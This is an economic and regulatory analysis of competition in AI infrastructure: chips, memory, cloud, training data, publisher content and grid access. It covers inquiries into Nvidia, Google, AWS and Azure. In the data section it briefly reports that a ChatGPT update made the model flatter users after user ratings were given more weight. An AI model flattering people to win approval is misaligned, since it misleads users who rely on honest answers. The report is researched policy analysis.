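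Once the processor and its memory are made, specialists package them together in one unit, a step that can also limit supply. Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) that the International Energy Agency counted shortages of packaging and memory among the limits on data-centre growth.

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips that can feed data to the processor quickly. Every AI chip used to train models in the cloud needs it, including the cloud providers' own, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. A developer unhappy with Nvidia can consider a TPU, but has no comparable alternative to the three memory makers.

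### Software and networking

Most AI developers write their programs in a general framework such as PyTorch, which passes the calculations to a lower layer of software supplied by the chip's maker. Nvidia's chips use CUDA, and AMD's use ROCm. The two are not interchangeable, so a developer who switches may have to rewrite parts of the program, test it again, and hire or train people who know the new system.

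CUDA benefits from a network effect. Programmers learn CUDA because many data centres have Nvidia chips, and data centres buy Nvidia chips because many programs work with CUDA. A competitor could still lose the sale even if its chip were just as fast and cheaper. Nvidia has invested heavily in CUDA and customers benefit from it, so a competition authority could hardly object to its popularity. The authority would have a better case if Nvidia made it artificially hard for programs to run on other chips.

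The lock-in seems weaker for running models than for training them. Japan's delegation reported that training needs a lot of computing capacity and mostly uses GPUs, which favours suppliers with well-developed software. Speed and energy efficiency matter more for running a model, and the Japanese authority saw more competition between chip suppliers there. This matters because running a popular model can cost far more than training it.

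Networking equipment connects the thousands of chips that work together on a large model. Nvidia entered this business by buying Mellanox in 2020, so it can sell both the chips and the connections between them. Customers can also build networks with equipment that follows the open Ethernet standard. According to Kleinhans, a data centre's performance increasingly depends on how well its parts work together, which may favour a company that supplies several of them.

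The European Commission's 2023 review of Broadcom's purchase of VMware shows how an authority can assess whether a merger threatens compatibility. Broadcom was dominant in a type of card that connects servers to storage, and VMware was the leading supplier of software that lets several programs share one machine. The Commission concluded that the merged company would probably be able to make VMware's software work less well with competitors' hardware, and would have a reason to do so. It approved the deal after Broadcom promised to give competitors the same technical access as its own hardware teams, at the same time.

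In 2024 the Commission unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for dividing work among GPUs. It found that the tools competitors needed to work with Nvidia's chips were open source or freely available, and that Nvidia could not easily see which programs used them. Excluding competitors would also have been unprofitable, because the market for Run:ai's type of software was tiny compared with Nvidia's GPU business. The finding covered only that small market and would not protect Nvidia in a case about CUDA itself.

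### Rented computing power

Only a few large technology companies and leading start-ups own their computing infrastructure, according to the Japanese delegation. Most other developers rent it, which spares them the cost of buying chips that may soon be obsolete and lets them adjust how much capacity they pay for as their needs change.

Bourreau considered cloud services generally less concentrated than AI chips, because smaller regional and specialised companies compete with the global ones. The 74% share covers all cloud services, so the share for AI computing alone could be higher or lower. The Japanese delegation reported that the large global providers also had high shares of rented GPU capacity. These providers can afford the investment and have access to the best chips. The OECD cites capital spending of $400 billion by the five largest American technology companies in 2025, and a forecast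 of $660 billion for 2026.

A supplier with market power at one layer may have a reason to encourage competition at the next. Helena Perrone, an economist at Toulouse Business School, gave Nvidia's partnerships with smaller cloud providers as an example of deals that can reduce dependence on dominant companies. Nvidia gains by having more customers, particularly ones that do not design their own chips. However, the smaller providers may come to depend on Nvidia.

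### How a supplier could use its position

Bundling can exclude a competitor even when every customer gets a discount. Suppose a data centre needs chips that only one company sells, for 1,000, and networking equipment, which the same company sells for 100 and a competitor for 90. The data centre would buy its networking equipment from the competitor. If the chip company then offers 3% off the chips to anyone who also buys its networking equipment, the full package costs 1,070, while the chips at full price plus the competitor's equipment cost 1,090. The 30 saved on the chips is equivalent to a 30% discount on the networking equipment, so the competitor has to cut its price from 90 to below 70 to win the sale.

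In a shortage, a chip supplier may not need discounts to keep customers from buying elsewhere, because it has more orders than chips and must decide who waits. A developer that receives its chips six months late may release its model after competitors have moved on. A customer that fears losing its place in the queue may therefore avoid buying from a competing chipmaker, even if nobody has threatened it. Without an explicit threat, it is hard to prove that a supplier penalises customers for buying elsewhere. The supplier may also have ordinary reasons to serve some customers first, such as an earlier order or a data centre that is ready to use the chips. An authority would want to compare how long similar customers waited and check whether their waits grew after they bought from another chipmaker.

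Cloud providers face the same choice when GPU capacity runs short, and some of the customers waiting for it compete with the providers' own AI models. Perrone added that a developer ordering capacity months ahead reveals something about its plans, which it may be reluctant to share with a supplier that is also a competitor.

Exclusive contracts and long-term commitments can also leave competitors short of supply if one buyer reserves most of a factory's output. But a memory maker may refuse to build a factory without guaranteed orders, and in that case the contract increases total supply. A contract's effect on competition depends more on its length and the share of the market it covers than on whether it is labelled exclusive.

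Cloud credits can gradually tie a start-up to one provider. The provider gives the start-up free computing power that it can use only on that provider's services. The start-up then builds its product with the provider's tools, some of which no other provider offers. When the credits run out, it has to pay full price or rebuild the product for another provider. Credits can still be good for competition, since they help companies that could not otherwise afford to start. The problem is the cost of switching, which authorities can try to reduce without banning credits.

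Cloud providers can also charge customers for moving data out of their services. In 2023 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, raised concerns about these "egress fees" and about technical limits on using different providers together. According to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti-trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*, Ofcom thought the fees could discourage customers from switching.

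How much the fees matter to an AI developer depends on how it uses the cloud. At an assumed price of 5 US cents per gigabyte, moving 2 million gigabytes once would cost $100,000, which a start-up would notice but which would hardly change the plans of a company spending tens of millions on training. The fees are a greater obstacle for a developer that wants to keep its data with one provider and regularly rent chips from another, because it pays each time it moves data. For many developers, though, rewriting software is likely to be the more expensive part of switching. The Japanese delegation noted that a developer can face both problems at once, because it may have to change cloud provider to get a different chip. The companies the delegation consulted disagreed about how serious this was, and some said that providers competed by making it easier to move.

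### What the OECD roundtable concluded

The OECD's staff drew four conclusions from the meeting, in OECD's *Résumé de la table ronde sur la concurrence* (2026):

- Vertical integration, partnerships and investments can make the supply of AI infrastructure more efficient, but they can also shut out competitors or add to existing advantages.
- Markets will stay open only if products from different suppliers work together and customers can switch at a manageable cost.
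- Competition authorities need to take account of innovation, rapid change and growing state intervention, and the usual indicators may not be enough.
- Authorities should cooperate internationally, because many components come from global supply chains.

These conclusions are cautious, and the staff noted that they did not necessarily represent a unanimous view. Two speakers were more definite. Perrone said that access to chips and computing power was currently the main source of market power in AI. Bourreau thought the chip market was highly concentrated but might be contestable, meaning that competitors could take business from Nvidia if it performed badly. Both views can be right, since a company may have a great deal of market power today and lose it within a few years.

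Participants also mentioned government investment in shared or public computing capacity, and they wanted state aid designed to avoid dependence on a single supplier. A government that pays for a national AI data centre and fills it with one company's chips may strengthen that company's market position while its own competition authority is investigating it.

In its written contribution, the business lobby BIAC warned that intervention without substantive evidence of specific harm could deter innovation and delay entry. That standard is reasonable for fines but harder to apply to mergers, which authorities have to rule on before any harm can occur. The OECD's staff acknowledged that authorities had completed few cases specifically about AI, so there is little evidence on whether acting early has helped or hurt.

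### The inquiries into Nvidia

The French investigation is the most advanced of those known in the G7. Officials searched Nvidia's offices in France in September 2023 as part of a broader inquiry into cloud computing, which later led to a separate case about the chipmaker. Umberto Berkani, the Autorité's general rapporteur, told journalists on 9 July 2026 that the investigation was nearly finished, but gave no date for a decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The general rapporteur runs investigations, and a separate board decides cases after the company has had a chance to defend itself. When the investigation ends, the Autorité may therefore bring formal charges, which would lead to a further stage of argument, or drop the case.

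The specific conduct under investigation is not public. In its 2024 opinion, the Autorité warned about the industry's dependence on CUDA. To find an abuse, it would need evidence of more than dependence, such as evidence that Nvidia imposed unfair terms or treated similar customers differently.

The US Department of Justice is conducting two inquiries into Nvidia. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, reported in October that the department was reviewing Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and was still investigating Nvidia's wider practices after several years. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* put the price at $13 billion and mentioned concerns about pressure on customers.

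The Hugging Face deal would take Nvidia into distributing models. One possible concern is that Nvidia could make models on the platform easier to use with its own chips than with AMD's or Google's. The European reasoning about Run:ai suggests that this risk depends on how easily developers could use other platforms. Nvidia would have little ability to exclude rivals if developers can easily publish and download the same models elsewhere, but moving might be harder if they rely on Hugging Face's tools and large community. Nvidia could also have a stronger reason to favour its own chips than in the Run:ai case, because a small change in GPU sales may be worth more to it than everything Hugging Face earns.

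Nvidia's financing of smaller cloud providers that buy its chips could expose it to a further antitrust case, according to LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026). Outside the G7, China's market regulator announced in September 2025 a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese competition law in connection with the Mellanox deal. The announcement came during trade talks between China and the United States, so the legal case is hard to separate from the politics.

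### The European and British cloud cases

The European Commission and the CMA have both investigated Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure. They saw many of the same problems but responded differently.

The Commission opened three investigations under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) on 18 November 2025, together with the Dutch competition authority. Two of them considered whether to designate AWS and Azure as "gatekeepers", services with special duties under the Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025), neither service met the thresholds for size, user numbers and market position that normally lead to designation. The Commission therefore had to show in another way that they were important gateways between businesses and their customers.

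The European Commission gave provisional reasons for its position on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in June 2026, in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). AWS and Azure were the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU and had held leading positions for many years. Their capacity and investment seemed to have grown well beyond those of competitors, and customers faced high switching costs. The Commission also thought that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when customers chose a cloud provider, and that AWS and Azure were keeping much of the extra demand created by AI. This reasoning supports a concern about access to customers at least as much as one about access to computing power.

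The European Commission made its final decision four days after the Paris summit. On 8 December, *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the Commission had designated both services and that the companies had six months to comply.

The practical effect will depend partly on the third investigation, which is examining whether the Act's existing duties can deal with unfair or restrictive practices in cloud services. That investigation is still open, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*. Legislators wrote many of the duties with consumer services such as app stores and search engines in mind. Easier switching would help a developer who has another provider to move to, but it would not increase the supply of GPUs during a shortage.

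In Britain, Ofcom's concerns led to a CMA market investigation that lasted almost two years. The independent group in charge found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power. On 31 July 2025, it recommended in the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* that the CMA give priority to investigating whether both should have "strategic market status". This status, the British counterpart of being a gatekeeper, would allow the CMA to impose rules designed for each company.

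The CMA's board decided otherwise in March 2026. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* says the board cited changes since the investigation, including steps by both companies to reduce egress fees and make their services work better with others. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* says it would keep talking to the companies, consult customers and competitors, and review progress after six months. The CMA directed its formal powers at Microsoft's business software instead.

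Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* pointed out that the companies' steps are not binding. The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword* reports differing opinions on this. Kip Meek, who chaired the investigation, called the decision "perfectly sensible and pragmatic" and saw voluntary change as a way to avoid the unintended effects of a formal remedy. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, warned that voluntary commitments were hard to enforce. Civo competes with the companies concerned and would benefit from stricter rules, but the warning is plausible. Amazon and Microsoft have the strongest reason to cooperate while a formal investigation remains a real possibility.

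The October review partly supported both views. The CMA acknowledged that the companies had cut switching fees but said they needed to do more (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). It kept a full investigation of the cloud sector under review (Reuters, *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers*, 2026). On the same day, it proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision.

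The CMA then turned to the technical side of switching, asking developers in November how they used Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, and tools that control who can access a cloud service. EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026) gave the deadline for replies as 3 December, the day before the Paris summit. The questions are sensible, because lower fees will not help much if customers still have to rebuild their systems to leave.

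### Is computing power decisive?

The OECD found many developers of AI models and frequent change among the leaders, which would be unlikely if control of computing power decided who could compete in AI. The number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over three years, the number offering the best performance available at a given price rose from 2 to 8, and each tended to hold such a position for only a few months. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

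Developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $17 million a year later and less than $3 million after two years. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in about 15 months, assuming it knew the same methods. The leader would have improved its own model by then, so efficiency gains help others follow closely but do not by themselves let them overtake.

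The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading proprietary models, although Chinese developers have faced American export controls on advanced chips. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in early December.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on the day of the Paris summit, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used for training. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. But Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

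The two statements are compatible. Researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, most of which never become products, and a company with more computing power can run more of them. A developer therefore needs more computing power to stay at the front than the size of its final training run suggests. Efficiency gains also do not necessarily reduce total demand, because people tend to use models more when they are cheaper. The OECD warns that agents use so much more computing per task that the effective cost of AI could rise even as the price of each unit falls.

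Computing power is a key input, but it matters much more for some developers than for others. A company can enter the market with an open-weight model and rented chips. One that wants to lead in research, or to serve hundreds of millions of users, needs far more capacity, which fewer suppliers can provide. A supplier could probably do the most harm to competition among these developers, and a count of 47 developers would not show this.

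### Does the memory shortage reflect market power?

In 2026 AI data centres took so much memory that phones and computers became more expensive. Supply agreements and fixed AI orders now account for about half of available memory capacity, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects average smartphone prices to rise about 29% in 2026 and shipments to fall about 14%.

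A surge in demand could produce all of this without any abuse. Suppose memory makers can produce 100 units, of which AI companies want 30 and everyone else wants 70. AI companies then want 50. The makers cannot build a factory in time, so the price rises until the other buyers cut their purchases to 50. The makers earn much more, and would even if there were a hundred of them. The OECD describes the supply of AI hardware as slow to respond to prices because fixed costs are high and development takes a long time, which fits this explanation.

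Market power may still affect how long the shortage lasts. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and each knows that building a large new factory would lower the price of everything it sells. Each might therefore prefer to expand slowly if it expects the other two to do the same. If they agreed to hold back, they would be forming a cartel, as memory makers have done before. In 2010 the European Commission fined memory makers, including Samsung and Hynix, about €331 million for fixing prices between 1998 and 2002. This history is a good reason to examine the industry closely, though it is not evidence that anyone is colluding now.

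Makers could also be expanding slowly out of ordinary caution. The OECD's staff told the roundtable that market conditions could change abruptly if demand fell short of expectations, and a company that had just built a factory would then suffer most. To tell caution from market power, an authority would need the makers' internal forecasts and investment plans. Idle production lines during a shortage would be suspicious, as would cancelling an expansion that the company expected to be profitable even at lower prices.

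The shortage can help new suppliers too. OECD staff pointed out that when customers cannot get what they want, they become more willing to try another supplier, and investors become more willing to finance one. This is more likely to help makers of ordinary memory than a fourth maker of high-bandwidth memory, which would need years to develop the product.

The most immediate competition problem may come from the buyers. A large technology company that reserves memory years ahead protects its own supply but leaves less for smaller chip designers and cloud providers, even if it does not intend to harm them. An authority that looked only at the three sellers would miss this effect. It would also need to examine how much capacity each large buyer has reserved and whether the buyer uses it.

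## Data for training and running models

Any number of developers can train on the same newspaper article, because copying data does not use it up, whereas two developers cannot use the same chip at once. When a developer lacks data, it is usually because the owner refuses to supply it, charges too much or keeps it secret, or because the law forbids its use.

### Kinds of data and who controls them

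Developers need data both to build a model and to run it. They train a model on large amounts of text, images or other material, and may then fine-tune it by training it further for a narrower purpose. When a user asks a question, a system that uses grounding fetches relevant content, such as a news report, and bases its answer on that content.

| Kind of data | Main use | Who controls access | What can keep other developers out |
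| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public web text | Training | Website owners | Technical blocks, copyright |
| Licensed archives | Training, grounding | Publishers and other rights holders | Price, exclusive contracts |
| Specialist data, such as medical scans | Models for particular jobs | Hospitals, companies, public bodies | Secrecy, privacy law |
| User interactions | Improving an existing product | The company that runs the product | Secrecy, privacy law |
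| Data made by other models | Training new or smaller models | The developer of the original model | Terms of use |
| Live content | Grounding | Website owners, search engines | Technical blocks, price |

One company's use of any of the six types of data does not by itself prevent another company from using it, though live content is a partial exception. An AI answer can replace a visit to the website that supplied the information, and a publisher that loses too many visits may publish less, leaving less content for every developer.

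Public web text is unlikely to give one developer much advantage, since competitors can collect most of the same pages. User interactions are more likely to give an advantage, because only the company that runs a product sees what people ask it and how they react to the answers. Specialist data can be decisive for a single product, such as a program that reads X-rays, without affecting the rest of the AI sector.

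### Does data entrench the leading companies?

The usual argument is that user data creates a feedback loop by improving the product, which attracts more users and so more data. A newcomer with few users would then fall further behind, even if its engineers were just as good.

The feedback loop is weaker for chatbots than it may seem. Developers cannot use all the conversations they record, because many business contracts forbid training on customers' data and many private users can opt out. The remaining conversations often don't show whether the answer was right. Users' ratings can also mislead developers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and later said that giving more weight to their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

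More data also helps less and less. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted a formula for a language model's prediction error:

error = E + A/N<sup>0.34</sup> + B/D<sup>0.28</sup>

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E, A and B are constants. Ten times as much text cuts the last term by about 48%, and a hundred times as much cuts it by nearly three-quarters, but no amount of text reduces E. The formula shows how a company with far more data can end up with only a slightly better model. However, it describes general text and the methods of 2022, so it does not measure the value of user interactions.

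ChatGPT is losing share to its competitors, which suggests that users' data does not decide the contest between chatbots. The feedback loop between users and data may still exist, but other factors, such as better models or Google's control of Android, seem to have outweighed it.

Synthetic data generated by other models lets newcomers manage with fewer users. A developer can have a strong model write millions of worked solutions and train a new model on them. This works particularly well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the solutions and discard the wrong ones. It has limits elsewhere. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output first lost rare cases and then deteriorated badly. Later experiments found that keeping the original human data in the training set largely prevented this. Models also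 cannot generate reliable accounts of recent events without data about them.

Newcomers can also buy data. News Corp licensed its journalism to OpenAI in 2024, in a deal that its own *Wall Street Journal* valued at more than $250 million over five years. *The New York Times* licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025 for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. These sums are small compared with a leading developer's computing bill, but a start-up could not afford many such deals. The licences cover finished articles, while the loop depends on records of how people use a company's products, which companies rarely sell.

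### Why search is the hardest case

The feedback loop looks much stronger in search. In its 2024 ruling that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly, a US federal court found that Google received about nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals together. In one comparison of the distinct phrases people had searched for on Google and Microsoft's Bing, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

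This gap can matter despite diminishing returns because some queries are rare. Suppose a large search engine receives 900 million queries a day and a small one 100 million. A common query that makes up one in 10,000 gives the large engine 90,000 examples a day and the small one 10,000, which is plenty for both. A rare query that makes up one in 100 million gives them nine and one. If an engine needs 90 examples to learn which results people find useful, the large one has them in 10 days and the small one in 90, by which time the query may be out of date.

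This affects AI developers because a chatbot that answers questions about current events needs something like a search engine. Google already has one, which also gives the company unusual access to the content itself.

Google's main crawler automatically collects web pages for both search and AI. The CMA concluded in its *Consultation* (2026) that publishers, meaning everyone who puts content on the web, had no realistic option but to allow it to crawl their sites. Google accounted for 37% of online referrals to the news and press publishers whose data the CMA analysed, more than all other third-party sources combined.

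A publisher could leave Google's index, or it could stay and forbid Google to show extracts from its pages. Forbidding extracts kept its content out of AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results) and AI Mode (Google's conversational search), but it also removed the text that helps people decide whether to click. In research Google published in 2019, showing less detail in this way cut traffic to publishers by 45%. If that figure still holds, a publisher that gets 37% of its referrals from Google, the average share, would lose about 17% of its referrals (45% of 37%) by forbidding extracts, and the full 37% by leaving the index.

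The same publisher loses almost nothing by refusing an AI start-up, and may gain a licence fee. Google can therefore get content for free that its competitors must buy or do without. Owen Meredith of the News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, called this an unfair advantage over other AI developers, including British start-ups, according to PPC Land's *Britain's watchdog aims for Google's AI*. His members also want start-ups to pay, so the interests of publishers and start-ups only partly align.

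The size of the advantage is uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic grew large without a dominant search engine, and a developer can train a good model without any particular newspaper's articles. Google probably gains most in grounding, because a competitor has to keep fetching live content and will have gaps wherever a publisher blocks it. To estimate the advantage, an authority would need to compare the quality of answers with and without the blocked sites and find out what licences for those sites would cost.

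### Investigations and rules on publishers' content

The Autorité dealt with an early version of this problem in March 2024, when it fined Google €250 million for breaking four of the seven commitments it had made to French publishers in 2022. Most of the case concerned payment for showing press content in search, but the Autorité also objected that Google had used press content for Bard without disclosing it. Until September 2023, publishers could not refuse this use without affecting how their content appeared in Google's other services. Google did not contest the facts. The Autorité did not decide whether the publishers' legal right to payment covered the use of their content for Bard, so the fine did not establish that AI developers must pay for training data.

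The European Commission opened a wider case in December 2025. According to *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, the Commission is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and video creators, or disadvantages rival AI developers by giving itself privileged access to their content. The second practice would harm competition in AI more directly.

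YouTube is the clearest example of privileged access. ITdaily's *EU investigates Google's use of online content for AI practices* explains that creators who upload videos must let Google use them for purposes that include AI training, without payment. YouTube's terms forbid other developers to train on the same videos. Creators can still give copies to anyone, but a developer would have to make separate deals with a vast number of them. Here Google controls the access that its rivals need, as in the foreclosure argument, whereas publishers decide for themselves whether to admit other crawlers.

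The Commission has spent part of 2026 assessing whether Google's AI opt-out solves the problem for publishers. Google announced the opt-out in June, according to The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that the Commission had sent publishers a questionnaire about it, with answers due on 28 August.

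Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode in France on 22 July. In August, French daily newspapers complained to the Autorité (Euronews, *Google AI summaries*, 2026), asking it to make Google pay for using their work in AI Overviews (Stanciuc, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*, 2026). The Autorité may have limited room to act, because national authorities generally cannot apply the EU ban on abuse of dominance to conduct that the Commission is already investigating.

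The latest known step in the case came on 29 October, when five other French groups representing magazines, trade titles, online publishers and digital marketing businesses announced a complaint to the Commission. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) noted that the groups had published neither the complaint nor any traffic figures, so outsiders cannot yet judge their evidence. The Commission could fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue or require it to change its conduct.

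The CMA has gone further than either. It had already given Google strategic market status in search, and on 3 June 2026 it used that status to impose the *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Most of the duties took effect on 3 December, the day before the Paris summit.

Publishers can now stop Google from using content it collects for search to train, fine-tune or ground AI models, and Google may not lower their search ranking for doing so. Google must offer this choice for individual pages by March 2027. It must also credit its sources clearly and tell publishers how often people see and click on their content in AI features.

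The opt-out has several gaps. Google doesn't have to remove content it has already added to its models. It cannot pay someone else to crawl a site that has opted out, but it can use open-source datasets that happen to contain the site's pages. Publishers cannot opt out of AI Mode but stay in AI Overviews, because the CMA thought more settings would make the choice too complicated.

Many publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI one themselves. The CMA thought this would work about as well as the opt-out but cost more. It also pointed out that someone would still have to check how Google used the pages it collected for search. That is a good answer to the claim that separate crawlers would make monitoring unnecessary, but they would have given publishers one control that did not depend on Google's cooperation.

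Google objected that publishers could free-ride by allowing grounding, which brings them traffic, while refusing the training that makes AI products possible. It also said the rules could restrict it more than its closest AI rivals. They do, but those rivals don't run a search engine that publishers depend on too much to leave. If a chatbot such as ChatGPT began sending publishers as many readers as Google does, the same concern would apply to its developer.

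An opt-out does not guarantee payment. If ten websites report the same event and one opts out, Google can summarise the other nine. The site that opted out loses its place in the summary, and people may still not visit it. A publisher with original investigations or specialist reviews has a stronger position, because Google cannot get the same material elsewhere. The CMA plans to monitor deals between Google and publishers, and told a parliamentary committee that it was ready to work on payment terms if the opt-out proved insufficient.

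Turkey, which is not in the G7, has already moved towards payment for publishers. On 8 October, its competition authority issued an interim order that lets news sites opt out of Google's AI features but still appear in its search results. Publishers also won non-discriminatory terms based on the value of their content, according to *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026).

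These opt-outs reduce Google's advantage by making its access to content more like that of other developers, but they do not give rivals any additional content. This may help competition, but it could also leave all AI products with less to draw on. The CMA expects little loss of quality, because Google has a large index and can pay for content it needs. KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, criticised the CMA's wider proposals for search on similar grounds, saying they would do little to make critical data available to competing search engines (KGI, 2026).

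### Privacy and copyright

Making Google share its search data would help competitors more directly, but the most useful records can also be the most revealing. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with names replaced by numbers. Within days, journalists identified one woman from her searches. The usual protection is to remove queries that only a few people have typed, but those rare queries are the ones small search engines most need help with.

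Privacy was in dispute when the EU specified how Google must share data with rival search engines and AI chatbots under the Digital Markets Act. Google sought a filter that would have removed more than 90% of distinct queries, but did not get it (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). The shared records also include each user's approximate location, given as a district that typically has 150,000 to 800,000 inhabitants. Most people are hard to identify in a district that large, but less reliably so when their query is unusual. Google's privacy objection is therefore legitimate, though the filter would also have protected its lead over rivals.

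Under the UK CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026), Google must give other companies free tools for transferring a person's search data if that person authorises it. Letting users decide avoids most of the privacy problem, but it will produce much less data unless a great many people authorise transfers, and those who do may not be typical users.

Privacy rules can also favour large companies. A company that runs email, maps and video services can ask a billion users for consent, while a newcomer has no existing users to ask and often cannot lawfully buy the same data. But protecting privacy sometimes helps competition. In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt prohibited Facebook from combining people's data from different services without their voluntary consent, partly because the combined data strengthened its market position.

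Copyright puts developers in conflict with the people whose work they use. EU law generally lets companies copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. The UK government is still working out its policy. American courts decide case by case whether training is fair use, an exception to copyright, and mistakes can be expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books, an amount that would probably have put a start-up out of business.

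If developers must pay for content, the form of payment affects competition. Suppose a publisher charges every developer a flat $60 million a year. That is 10 cents per user for a company with 600 million users and $10 per user for one with 6 million. A fee for each answer that uses the publisher's content would cost both companies the same per answer. A competition authority could therefore support payment to publishers and still object to terms that only the largest developers can afford.

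### Could an exclusive licence shut competitors out?

In February 2024 the discussion site Reddit agreed to give Google direct access to its posts, for training and other uses, reportedly for about $60 million a year. The agreement was not exclusive, and Reddit reached another with OpenAI in May.

Exclusivity would have been expensive for Google. Suppose three other developers would each have paid Reddit $60 million a year. Reddit would give up $180 million a year by dealing only with Google, so it would want at least $240 million from Google instead of $60 million. If Google earned $20 a year from each user who switched to its products, it would need 9 million people to switch because rivals lacked Reddit's posts to cover the extra $180 million. That is less than 1% of ChatGPT's monthly users. A small developer could never recover the extra cost this way, so authorities should worry more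 about exclusive licences held by companies with very large numbers of users.

Whether people would switch depends on which Reddit data the rivals lost. Many developers had probably already collected Reddit's older posts, so losing the archive might make little difference to training. New posts are harder to replace. ChatGPT consulted Reddit for most of the initial questions in the Autorité's shopping experiment, although this does not show how much worse its answers would have been without the site.

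In the summer of 2024 Reddit began to block crawlers whose operators had no agreement with it, and its new posts disappeared from Bing. For a time Google was the only large search engine that showed them. Reddit said this had nothing to do with its deal with Google and that some search engines would not make enforceable promises about using its content for AI. If so, Reddit had a reasonable motive, but users of other search engines were no better off than if Google had bought exclusive rights. An authority that read only the contract would have missed this.

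## Energy and grid connections

A data centre can usually choose among many generators but has only one grid to connect to. One company normally runs the high-voltage network in a region, and without a connection to it, a site cannot use cheap power or chips. An AI developer needs a suitable site, a large enough connection, a steady supply and a tolerable price, and cannot do without any of them.

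The concern is that a large technology company might take so much of the available grid capacity that its smaller rivals have to wait for years. The network company is generally a regulated monopoly with no AI business of its own, so it has nothing to gain by shutting out an AI developer.

### Demand and the queue for connections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises mostly wealthy countries, published its annual *World Energy Outlook* on 19 November 2026. According to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), data centres could use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. An earlier IEA report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, put their consumption at 485 TWh in 2025 and projected 950 TWh for 2030, around 3% of world demand.

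Data centres cluster, which makes a 3% share harder to manage than it would be if they were spread evenly. Nearly half of American capacity is in five regions, and data centres use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity. Asianet Newsable's account of the November report lists Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland as places where planned projects far exceed what the grid can now support, though many of those projects will never be built.

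AI sites are also much larger than conventional data centres. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reported that 93 large AI sites have a combined projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts (GW), comparable to the demand of Great Britain. The average is about 540 megawatts (MW) per site, while a conventional data centre needs 10 to 25 MW.

More than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting for a connection worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The figure includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as large consumers of electricity, so it is a poor guide to demand from data centres. The IEA thinks that better grid technology and more flexible rules could allow up to 1,600 GW of these projects to connect in the near term. For example, a data centre might get a connection sooner if it agrees to use less power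 at peak times. If the IEA is right, much of the shortage comes from how networks allocate their capacity.

The harm a long queue for a grid connection does to a developer depends on whether it wants to train models or run them. A developer can train a model far from its users, but running one for the public usually requires a site with fast connections to large cities. Google's project in Châteauroux and Microsoft's in Alsace suggest that AI companies are willing to build away from the usual clusters. A competition authority might therefore find that a shortage of grid connections around Paris gives no company much power over training but restricts competition in services that need quick responses.

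### What a year's delay costs

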